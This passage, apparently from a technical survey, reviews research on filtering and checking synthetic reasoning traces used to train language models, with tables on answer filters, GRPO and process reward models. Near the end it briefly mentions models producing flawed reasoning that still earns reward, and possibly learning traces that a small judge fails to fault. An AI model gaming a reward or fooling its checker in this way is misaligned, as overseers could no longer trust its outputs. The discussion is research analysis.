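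To test answer filtering, they generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and drew 31,600 from what remained. This keeps the size equal, which many studies of filtering do not. The results for maths questions were:

| Filter | All benchmarks | Maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None, all 63,200 answers | 41.9% | 65.6% |
| Random half | 41.6% | 64.8% |
| Shortest answers | 41.1% | 63.7% |
| English answers only | 41.1% | 63.1% |
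| Answers verified by a GPT model | 40.0% | 61.4% |
| No long paragraphs | 38.0% | 64.5% |

Keeping only verified answers did worse than keeping a random selection of the same size. As in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, the reason may be that easy questions supply more of the verified answers. Selecting answers with a text classifier worked best for programming, and keeping the longest answers worked best for science, but neither clearly beat training on all the data.

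Results from other stages of the project are more mixed. For the original 114,000-example set, verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%. These differences are several times the standard errors, which account for variation between test runs but not between training runs. In a programming experiment with 16,000 examples in each set, keeping only Python solutions that passed model-written tests lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 38.5% to 36.0%.

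The teacher's accuracy poorly predicted how useful its traces were for training. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, by 8 points on GPQA-Diamond and 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's traces averaged 1.9 points more than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's in the programming experiment, and 2.6 more in the maths one.

The researchers then combined the best choices into a set of 1.2 million examples, with 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. At 16 answers each, that is about 75,000 questions, not many more than s1's original pool. The effect of size on the same 7-billion-parameter student varied by benchmark:

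| Benchmark | Before training | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| MATH500 | 70.8% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% |

Increasing the training data twelvefold from 100,000 examples raised the score by one point on MATH500 and by more than 12 points on each AIME. A researcher who tested only on MATH500 would have concluded that 100,000 examples were enough. The final model averaged 55.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size.

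This is evidence that more data helps after careful selection. In scaling experiments with 316 to 31,600 examples, most of the recipe's improvement came from the question sources, the question filters and the teacher. The resulting set also outperformed LIMO and a version of the s1 set when the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The project adopted question filtering and rejected answer filtering, which are easy to confuse when both are called quality control.

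### More samples from a weaker model

None of these studies measured how many traces with correct answers had flawed reasoning, but Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) did in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*. They weighed that rate against the number of solutions, asking whether a developer with a fixed amount of computation should draw a few from a strong model or more from a weaker one.

A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If it writes S solutions of W tokens to each of n problems, the total is

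cost = n × S × W × 2P

Setting the cost equal for a small and a large model cancels n, W and the 2, which leaves

S(small) = S(large) × P(large) / P(small)

Gemma2-27B has three times as many parameters as Gemma2-9B, so the smaller model can write three solutions with the compute the larger one uses for one. This ratio assumes that both models' solutions have the same average length, and it ignores differences in hardware. With long reasoning traces, the smaller model could write twice as many tokens per solution, and it would then produce only 1.5 solutions for each one from the larger model.

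The researchers compared one solution per problem from the larger model with three from the smaller model (the low budget), and ten with thirty (the high budget). They filtered all the solutions by final answer. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the smaller model's data covered 11% more problems at the low budget and 6% more at the high budget. It also had 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem at the low budget and 125% more at the high budget.

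The drawback was a higher false-positive rate, by 7 percentage points on MATH and 2 on GSM8K. People rated 50 solutions from each model. If about a fifth were flawed, the difference between two samples of that size would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, so these ratings alone would be weak evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings of 500 solutions showed a similar pattern.

One of the flawed solutions concerns the probability that three dice show numbers whose product is 180. The model wrote that the numbers must be 1, 3 and 6, counted three ways to roll them, and got 3/216, or 1/72. But the product of 1, 3 and 6 is 18, and those numbers can appear in six orders. The only numbers that work are 5, 6 and 6, which can appear in three orders, so the final answer was still correct.

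Despite such solutions, the smaller model's data produced more accurate students in almost every comparison. The table gives relative gains over training on the larger model's data, so a gain of 6% would raise an accuracy of 30% to 31.8%.

| Student | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | About equal |
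| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Even the 27-billion-parameter model improved more when trained on the smaller model's solutions than on its own. Bansal and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the students' false-positive rates on MATH, averaging three rounds of ratings. Students trained on the smaller model's data had rates no higher than the others, despite the extra flaws in that data. Jiang and colleagues found otherwise in medicine, where their students probably had less prior knowledge.

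In a control experiment where each model wrote one solution per problem, students trained on the smaller model's data did worse than those trained on the larger model's. The smaller model's solutions were less useful on average, and only their greater number made up for this in the main comparison.

Covering more problems and including a variety of solutions to each one both helped the students. The researchers compared keeping every correct solution out of 30 per problem, keeping one correct solution out of 30, and drawing only one solution. The second method covers as many problems as the first, but with one solution each instead of about 11. All three students did best with the first method and worst with the third.

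The advantage was larger with two commercial models. Google charged 35 times as much per token for Gemini 1.5 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the researchers drew 35 solutions from Flash for each one from Pro. Flash's solutions covered 81% of the problems, compared with 61.1% for Pro's, and the three students trained on them showed relative gains of 10.9% to 31.6% over those trained on Pro's. Drawing only five solutions from Flash for each one from Pro cost a seventh as much and still produced better students. Prices include profit margins, so the comparison reflects spending rather than computation.

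The advantage of the smaller model's data was less reliable when coverage was similar. At the high budget, the two Gemma models covered about the same number of MBPP's programming problems. The larger model's data was then better for training Gemma-7B, but the smaller model's data was still better for training Gemma2-9B.

### Without reference answers

The case for the weaker model depends heavily on the filter. Suppose the smaller model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and the larger one in 40%. Three attempts by the smaller model produce at least one correct solution 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), compared with 40% for one attempt by the larger. If the developer has the reference answer, the filter discards the failures, so the extra attempts only add correct solutions. Without the filter, 70% of the smaller model's solutions in the training set are wrong, compared with 60% of the larger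 model's, and generating more solutions does not change either percentage.

Bansal and colleagues repeated their MATH experiments without using the reference answers. More than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma models had wrong answers. Removing the solutions that a language model labelled wrong reduced this share to about 25%. With or without this filter, students trained on the larger model's data now performed slightly better.

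The Gemini models were wrong 40% to 48% of the time before any filtering, and the cheaper model's data still produced better results. But for two of the three students, training on five unfiltered Flash solutions per problem worked better than training on 35. The researchers attribute this to the greater number of bad solutions among the 35.

Wrong answers are not always this harmful, as Yu and colleagues found with their student models. But the 2024 Gemma models failed much more often than recent teachers do, and many of their errors may have been worse than a mistake in the last few lines.

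### Spending a fixed budget

More samples are the best use of a budget when the developer has reliable reference answers, lucky guesses are rare, and many problems still lack a correct solution. If the generator solves a problem with probability p, the chance that it fails k times and then succeeds is p(1 − p)^k, which is highest when p = 1/(k + 1). After four attempts at every problem, a fifth attempt produces the first correct solution about 8% of the time at p = 0.2, 3% at p = 0.5, and 2% at p = 0.02. Extra attempts should therefore go to problems that are hard for the generator but that it can sometimes solve.

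When the student already solves most of the current problems, it is better to spend money on harder ones. Experiments with LIMO and OpenThoughts support this for competition maths, provided the teacher can solve the new problems. If the aim is to teach a format to a model that already knows the subject, a thousand well-chosen examples may be enough, and any extra money is better spent on choosing them.

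Closer checking is most justified where the student must learn facts or methods from the traces, as in medicine, law or unfamiliar software, and where no reference answer exists. If the developer checks only traces that pass the answer filter, checking adds proportionally less compute on harder problems, because fewer traces pass. When a fraction p of traces pass, the generator writes 1/p traces on average for each one that passes. If checking a trace takes c times as much compute as writing it, total compute rises by a fraction c × p.

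If an automatic check costs as much as writing the trace (c = 1), checking adds 50% to the cost when p = 0.5 but only 2% when p = 0.02. On hard problems, traces with correct answers are also most likely to contain bad reasoning, so a developer who can't afford to check every trace should start with those problems.

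## Repeated filtering and reinforcement learning

Filtering a set of traces once does not change the generator, but a loop such as STaR's retrains it between rounds, so the same check acts on a different mix of traces each time. A filter that removes too few flawed traces in one pass may therefore remove most of them over several passes.

### A model of repeated rounds

In a single round, filtering multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by 1/g, where g is the chance that an unsound trace reaches the right answer. Suppose that training then makes the model reproduce exactly the mix of traces that passed. The next round starts from the improved odds and multiplies them by 1/g again. If v₀ is the sound share at the start and vₙ the share after n rounds, then

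vₙ / (1 − vₙ) = v₀ / (1 − v₀) × (1/g)ⁿ

On a four-option question, where g = 0.25, the odds that a trace is sound quadruple every round. A model that starts with 2% sound traces has odds of 1 to 49, and four rounds raise them to about 5 to 1.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.25 | 2% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% |
| g = 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% |
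| g = 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If g = 1, every unsound trace passes and the share never moves, however many rounds the developer runs.

If sound traces reach the right answer only with probability α, each round multiplies the odds by α/g instead. The formula also assumes that training reproduces the surviving mix exactly, whereas real training moves a model only part of the way toward it. The formula also assumes enough samples. If v = 0.02, four attempts at a problem will usually include no sound trace, so any that pass will be flawed, and training on them makes their flaws more common.

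The most doubtful assumption is that all unsound traces have the same g. Suppose that 2% of traces are sound, 97% contain errors with g = 0.25, and 1% contain an error that never affects the answer. The sound share rises to 7%, 22%, 44% and 59% over four rounds, whereas it would reach 84% if all unsound traces had g = 0.25. It can't exceed 67%, because filtering doesn't change the 2-to-1 ratio of sound traces to traces with the error that always passes.

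A varied set of problems can lower g for a false method such as cancelling matching digits, because the method gives wrong answers to some of them. Variety doesn't help against a false remark that doesn't affect any answer.

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, proved a related result for a simplified version of STaR without hints. They treat a solution as a fixed number of steps, each of which selects one of several possible states, only one of them correct. They assume that each step depends only on the previous one and that the trained model exactly reproduces the steps that survive filtering. If the starting model beats random guessing at every step, its steps become more accurate each round, and the chance that a wrong step enters the training data shrinks towards zero.

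Their smallest example has two steps with two options each. A trace with a wrong first step reaches the right answer only if the second step is also wrong and cancels the error. If each step is right with probability p, the surviving steps are right with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). Over three rounds, this raises p from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96%. The loop makes a model worse if it starts below chance, with p falling from 40% to 31% and then 16%. Zelikman and colleagues met a similar threshold in practice when they could not get their loop started with GPT-2, a small model, even on arithmetic.

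In this setting, an error always leads to a wrong answer unless a second error cancels it. The proof therefore doesn't cover errors that don't affect the answer, which are the ones repeated filtering can't remove.

### The same test at every step

RLVR makes the rounds much shorter. The developer samples a few attempts at a batch of problems, checks the final answers, adjusts the model slightly and samples again, often for hundreds of steps. This is the same check an answer filter uses, and it still doesn't evaluate the reasoning.

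GRPO gives each attempt a reward r, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts reach the right answer, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. An attempt with flawed reasoning and the right answer gets 1.73, the same as one with sound reasoning. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

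Unlike filtering, GRPO also learns from wrong answers, but this may matter less than it seems. Xiong and colleagues improved their repeated filtering by limiting the size of each update and correcting for changes in the model since it wrote the solutions. This raised their 7-billion-parameter model's average to 56.1%, almost level with GRPO. The model also learned faster at first with filtering than with GRPO, but its solutions lost variety sooner and GRPO eventually overtook filtering.

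Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves when the check makes mistakes. Let b be the probability that the model writes a bad solution to a problem, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. Their equation for the change in b over time is

db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)², where J = α − g

In this equation, α is the chance that the check accepts a good solution and g is the chance that it accepts a bad one. If J is positive, bad solutions die out, and checking errors only slow this down. If J is zero, the share of bad solutions stays the same on average, and if J is negative, bad solutions take over. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was above about zero and fell when J was below that, as the equation predicts.

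The equation also has b = 1 as a fixed point, so training can't create a good solution that the model never samples. It again uses a single g for all bad solutions, which fits random mistakes in the reward but not a wrong program that weak unit tests always accept. Such a program gets the same reward as a correct one, so training can't remove it.

### The argument that answer rewards favour sound reasoning

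Wen and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to reasoning. They assume that sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones (α > g), that the attempts at a problem include both right and wrong answers, and that there are enough of them for stable averages. From this they prove that the expected advantages are

sound trace: (1 − v)(α − g)/σ

unsound trace: −v(α − g)/σ

The first is positive and the second negative, so training should make sound reasoning more common on the problems it uses. The assumption that α > g is called the "Logic Prior".

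For v = 0.02, α = 1 and g = 0.25, the expected advantage is 1.67 for sound traces and −0.03 for unsound ones. The second figure is an average over the quarter of unsound traces that reach the right answer, which each get 1.67, and the rest, which each get −0.60. The theorem shows that unsound traces decline as a group, but a particular flaw can still spread if it usually comes with the right answer. Wen and colleagues suspect that traces reinforced in this way explain the mixed languages and poor readability of DeepSeek's early model R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without example traces.

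To test their argument, they used CoT-Pass@K ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), their version of pass@N that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. If G attempts include D that meet both conditions, the estimate for one problem is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Ordinary pass@K replaces D with the number of correct answers. For example, if four of ten attempts have the right answer but only one of those is sound, pass@2 is 67% and CoT-Pass@2 is 20%.

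Reading so many traces by hand was impractical, so the researchers used the 8-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to check them for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps. The model judged each trace three times, and the researchers reported results for three pass rules, requiring at least one, at least two or all three verdicts to be favourable. Repeated judgments reduce random mistakes, but the model may make the same mistake each time on an argument too difficult for it.

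The judge rejected one solution to a problem about a rhombus centred at the origin with its corners on the curve x²/20 − y²/24 = 1. The task is to find the largest number that is less than BD², the square of one diagonal, for every such rhombus. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, assumed that the rhombus was a square, which is false in general. It then put a corner at (a/2, a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal, although that point is too far from the centre. BD² for a square on this curve is 960, but the misplaced corner led the model to 480, which is the right answer to the original problem.

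Measured by CoT-Pass@K, the trained model clearly outperformed the base model on AIME. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 because the base model could already solve most of those problems given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. The training problems were all maths questions with whole-number answers, and the theorem does not guarantee any benefit on new problems.

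### What remained after 400 steps

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with the same base model and about 17,000 problems, judging the traces as training progressed. The share of correct answers that had correct reasoning rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time, but on a typical one of these problems, the judge still faulted the reasoning in about 30% of the traces.

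At that point, GRPO can't improve the reasoning further, because attempts that all have the right answer each get an advantage of zero. Most of the remaining flaws also don't lead to a wrong answer. This resembles the ceiling in the mixed example above, where a small group of errors with g = 1 remains after every round.

The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of training. Traces from later stages produced better students on AIME, even when the judge had found errors in them, and traces from the fully trained model produced a student that nearly matched that model. A student trained only on the base model's correct-answer traces, which amounts to one round of filtering, began to guess less. But the students' accuracy doesn't measure how many false steps remain in the traces.

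The evidence also depends on how well the judge detects errors. Wen and colleagues point out that the improvement could also mean the model learned to write traces in which this particular judge finds no errors. The model never received the judge's verdicts, so it had no direct incentive to fool the judge. But a small judge might still miss errors in longer and more orderly traces.

### When the reasoning gets worse

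Other experiments show that answer rewards can fail to improve reasoning or can harm it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* used two automatic measures on 40 ReasoningGym tasks. The first tests faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on its reasoning. It cuts a trace short at each token and measures how much the model's probability of giving its final answer changes. If the probability is the same with almost no trace, the model did not rely on the reasoning. The second is a loose test of whether the trace contains enough to support an answer. It removes the answer from the trace and checks whether another model, given the trace, reaches the same answer with and without seeing the question.

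After RLVR, Qwen2.5-3B relied less on its traces on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the traces became less sufficient on 17. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures were low at the end of training, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

Wen and colleagues' assumption fails in such cases, because α equals g when the answer doesn't depend on the trace. But the effect is reversible. A small amount of SFT on good traces before RLVR raised both measures, as did rewarding them directly, without a loss of accuracy.

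*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports opposite results on two tasks. When scheduling activities, the trained model produced the exact list of activities at least once in 256 attempts on 64% of the problems, up from 14% before training. When the task was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers, rewarding only the answer soon led the model to stop writing out its reasoning. Its answers improved, but it remained poor at giving the subsequence itself.

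Long training can also undo early progress. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a paper on questions about images, RLVR raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, but the share of responses whose reasoning did not match the answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Lin and colleagues found a similar rise in contradictions during training on legal tasks.

Hard problems seem to benefit least. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to judge the reasoning in traces with correct answers, comparing groups of 100 problems. Reasoning was better on problems that the model had often solved from the start. On a group that the paper classes as unlearnable, the reasoning stayed poor throughout training. One possible reason, based on the simple model, is that sound traces are so rare on these problems that a handful of attempts seldom includes one.

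### Human judgments in 2022

Before the term RLVR existed, Uesato and colleagues compared answer and step supervision on GSM8K, using a base model with 70 billion parameters. For each of ten trained models, people checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct final answers. Uesato and colleagues call the false-positive rate "trace error."

Their final-answer method was a variant of STaR that generated 96 solutions per problem and ran for up to five rounds. They started it from either a model with five worked examples in its prompt or a model already trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions. In the first case, they did not carry over solutions from earlier rounds because those solutions contained many faulty steps.

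Besides the process reward model, the researchers trained an outcome reward model, which learned to predict at each step whether the solution would end in the right answer. They could use either model to choose among the 96 solutions, during training or at the end.

| Training | Final choice | Trace errors (range) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt examples, then answer filtering | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
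| Human solutions only | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Human solutions, then answer filtering | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Prompt examples, then answer filtering | Outcome reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Prompt examples, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |
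| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |

The low end of each range counts a trace as flawed only if both readers found an error, and the high end counts it if either did. The ranges are wide, and the top two rows overlap, so the difference between 19.8% and 11.4% is suggestive at best. The rates of 3.4% and 3.8% are too close to rank the two kinds of reward model. The low rates with reward models are more convincing because they recur across several methods.

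Some of the recorded errors are minor. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and by 2 again to get 12, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". A reader marked another solution wrong because of a blank line that the researchers considered harmless.

The methods in the top two rows differ by only 1.2 percentage points in wrong answers. Both push the model towards right answers, and in arithmetic a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, so either can remove most errors. The remaining flaws are in traces that still reach the right answer. Filtering treats those traces as successes, whereas SFT on human solutions shows the model what each step should look like. Answer accuracy also counts the flawed traces as successes, so it can't show this difference.

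Multiplying the two success rates gives a rough estimate of how often a model reached the right answer through sound reasoning. The estimate is 61% of problems for answer filtering from prompt examples, 69% for human solutions alone, and 84% for the best method.

The best method's reward model was trained only on labels based on final answers, yet its step scores agreed with those labels less often (77%) than with human labels of the steps (85%). Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that this result may not carry over to subjects where wrong steps often lead to right answers. In those subjects, the model would learn to give such steps high scores.

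### Rewarding the steps directly

Rewarding steps during reinforcement learning does not guarantee sound traces either. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, using an outcome reward, a process reward, and mixtures of the two. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They checked the traces for 45 test questions.

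| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |

The process reward gave the highest accuracy but the lowest share of valid traces, even though the paper's abstract describes the steps it produces as more valid. The traces were long and often contained contradictions. Matching numbers from a reference solution is a weak test of an argument, because a model can repeat correct calculations without connecting them, and a sound solution that uses a different method may receive little reward.

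Each result comes from a single training run, and with 45 questions the 18-point difference between the outcome and process rewards has a standard error of roughly 10 points. The untrained model's accuracy is also a poor baseline, since the researchers measured it without asking for any reasoning. The comparison is best read as a warning that the value of rewarding steps depends on how well those steps are checked.

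*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training directly on a process reward model's scores, or simply adding them to the outcome reward, is unstable. As the model being trained changes, it writes traces unlike those the process reward model was trained on. The paper's method uses the scores only to select training examples, keeping correct answers with well-rated steps and wrong answers with poorly rated ones. This improved both accuracy and reasoning quality.

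### Recovery from corrupted traces

Developers often run SFT before reinforcement learning, so it matters whether the second stage can repair damage from the first. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They collected wrong solutions from an early training run and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or skipping a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct GSM8K solutions and recalculated the later steps.

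The researchers varied the type of mistake (six types), its position (first or last equation), the share of corrupted traces (ten levels, from 10% to 100%), and whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong. With one clean set for comparison, this gave 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 + 1 = 361 training sets. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, then trained each copy with GRPO on the original questions and correct answers.

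After SFT alone, pass@2 accuracy (the share of problems solved in at least one of two attempts) was 43.6% with clean traces and averaged 13.8% with fully corrupted ones. After GRPO, it was about 60% in both cases, and even the worst model trained on corrupted traces scored only 1.8 points below the one trained on clean traces. A model's accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with its accuracy after GRPO.

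SFT still helped, since GRPO reached only 35.0% without it. But SFT on only eight three-line examples with meaningless sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised the final result to 69.3%, higher than with the full set of clean solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the layout of a solution and reinforcement learning then finds the method. Part of SFT's benefit may come from the scoring, which accepts an answer only in an exact format. The gap between GRPO with and without SFT shrinks from 39 points with one attempt to less than 10 with 32 attempts, so the model without SFT could often solve the problems, but less reliably.

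The corrupted traces with wrong steps and a correct final answer were the most like false positives. They did less damage during SFT than the sets with wrong final answers, and the set with correct steps and a wrong answer did the most damage. The traces with wrong steps and a correct answer are still an imperfect substitute for the false positives that pass a real filter, because the program replaced the answer without making the steps lead to it.

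Misra and colleagues scored only final answers, so the recovery to 60% shows that the models learned to solve the problems, but not that they stopped writing false steps. They also used one small model and one set of arithmetic problems, where most errors lead to wrong answers, so GRPO can penalise them. They suggest that developers may not need to remove every faulty step from synthetic traces if reinforcement learning follows. But in medicine or law, where a false claim often leaves the answer unchanged, the same training would do much less to discourage such claims.

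## Checking the steps as well as the answer

A developer who wants sound traces can apply a second filter, which examines the steps, to the traces that pass the answer filter. If the second filter accepts a sound trace with probability a and a flawed one with probability b, it multiplies the odds that a trace is sound by a/b. A low b removes flawed traces, and a high a avoids wasting good ones. The main options differ in both, and in cost:

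| Check | What it covers | Main cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | Each step, often up to the first error | Skilled readers' time | Missing subtle errors that leave the answer unchanged |
| Process reward model | Each step | Step labels for its training | Repeating the faults in those labels |
| Language-model judge | The whole trace | A large model's time for every trace | Rejecting sound work |
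| Problem-specific rubric | The whole trace, against a list of criteria | One rubric per problem | Missing errors outside the list |
| Agreement across traces | Steps that several traces share | Several traces per problem | Keeping common errors and dropping rare methods |
| Formal proof | Every formal step | Translation into a formal language | Proving a statement that differs from the question |

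### Human step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRM800K, a set of human step labels that researchers still use as a baseline. Labellers marked each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems, about 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues collected.

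To get the most from the labelling effort, the researchers mainly showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, because their current process reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. The resulting labels are less suitable for a developer who wants to find flaws behind correct answers, because they include relatively few such cases. Uesato and colleagues' readers also agreed least on these cases.

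Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on the labels and scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct. A solution with 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being correct, would score 67%, so a fixed cut-off would reject many long solutions. The highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. These percentages measure only final answers, so they don't show how many of the chosen solutions had sound reasoning.

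A smaller experiment provides more direct evidence about false positives. The researchers trained two sets of outcome reward models on the same solutions, one using labels from final-answer checks and the other using the large process reward model's labels for whole solutions. The second set was noticeably better at choosing solutions. The researchers attribute this to better labels for solutions that reached the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

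### Step labels made from final answers

Most developers can't afford 800,000 human labels, so many label steps automatically. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, which Setlur and colleagues also used on failed attempts. If M of N continuations from a step reach the reference answer, the step's score is M/N.

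*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer and for models that estimate whether a step is correct. Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer, using the same final-answer check as the answer filter. If a trace cancels the 6s in 16/64 and writes 1/4, nearly every continuation will end in 1/4, which is the right answer, so the invalid step gets a score near 1.

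The method can also miss an error that does matter, because the model continuing the solution may correct it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) counts a partial solution as correct if any continuation succeeds, explicitly setting false positives aside. If a model recovers from a false step in 10% of its attempts, this rule marks the step correct 57% of the time with eight continuations and 81% of the time with 16. The rule can also mark a sound step wrong when the problem is hard. If the model can finish from that step only 2% of the time, all eight continuations fail 85% of the time.

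Several papers try to repair the labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find continuations that succeed by correcting the step being labelled, and counts those as failures. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with a positive label but very few successful continuations act like mislabelled examples in training. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that Monte Carlo labels produced much worse reward models than labels from people or a language-model judge. It therefore keeps only solutions for which the judge and the continuations give the same location for the error.

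The difference appears in scores on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) collected the scores below in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Each score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The third and fourth columns give scores on the easiest and hardest of the test's four parts.

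| Model | Source of training labels | GSM8K | OmniMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Monte Carlo | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | No further training | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Monte Carlo, with noise reduction | 81.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Outcomes only, with written reasoning | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |

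The two 7-billion-parameter models differ by 6 points on grade-school problems and by 37 on the hardest ones. The noise reduction method in the fourth row comes from *SCAN* (2025). Training with this method made the smaller model better at checking easy solutions, but worse at checking hard ones than it was without training.

The model in the last row seems to contradict this account, since it also learned only from outcomes. Fan and colleagues had it write an analysis of a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the whole solution was right, but they rewarded only that final prediction. A version that reasons at greater length improved even more, from 60.3 to 85.2, after training on just 3,200 solutions.

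Their explanation is that careful step-checking helps a model predict the outcome, so the reward encourages it. They derive a lower bound on how much information the written analysis Z must contain about the true step labels Y:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

R is the model's internal representation before it starts writing, D is the true outcome, Pₑ is the rate of wrong predictions, and H measures uncertainty. The last term is small if knowing which steps are correct determines whether the solution is right. If false steps often lead to right answers, the term is large and the bound guarantees little.

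The experiments fit this explanation. On tasks for agents, where single steps are less closely tied to success, the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at predicting outcomes, while its step-checking improved and then got worse. Outcome labels can therefore train a good step checker in mathematics, but this is likely to be harder in medicine and law.

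A process reward model can also help select examples during reinforcement learning, as in Ye and colleagues' method. About 26% of their base model's correct responses had flawed reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of correct responses after ordinary GRPO and in 6% with the added selection, so most of the improvement came with outcome rewards alone.

### One judge's error table

A language-model judge needs no step labels, because a developer can prompt it to look for errors. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human annotators on 859 solutions. The paper implies that all 859 had correct answers, because it labels each one a true or false positive, and both terms refer to solutions with correct answers.

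| | Gemini accepts | Gemini rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, according to people | 462 | 93 | 555 |
| Flawed, according to people | 9 | 295 | 304 |
| Total | 471 | 388 | 859 |

Keeping only the solutions Gemini accepted would reduce the flawed share from 35% (304 of 859) to 2% (9 of 471), but would lose 17% of the sound solutions. The filter accepts 83% of sound solutions (a) and 3% of flawed ones (b), so it multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by about 28.

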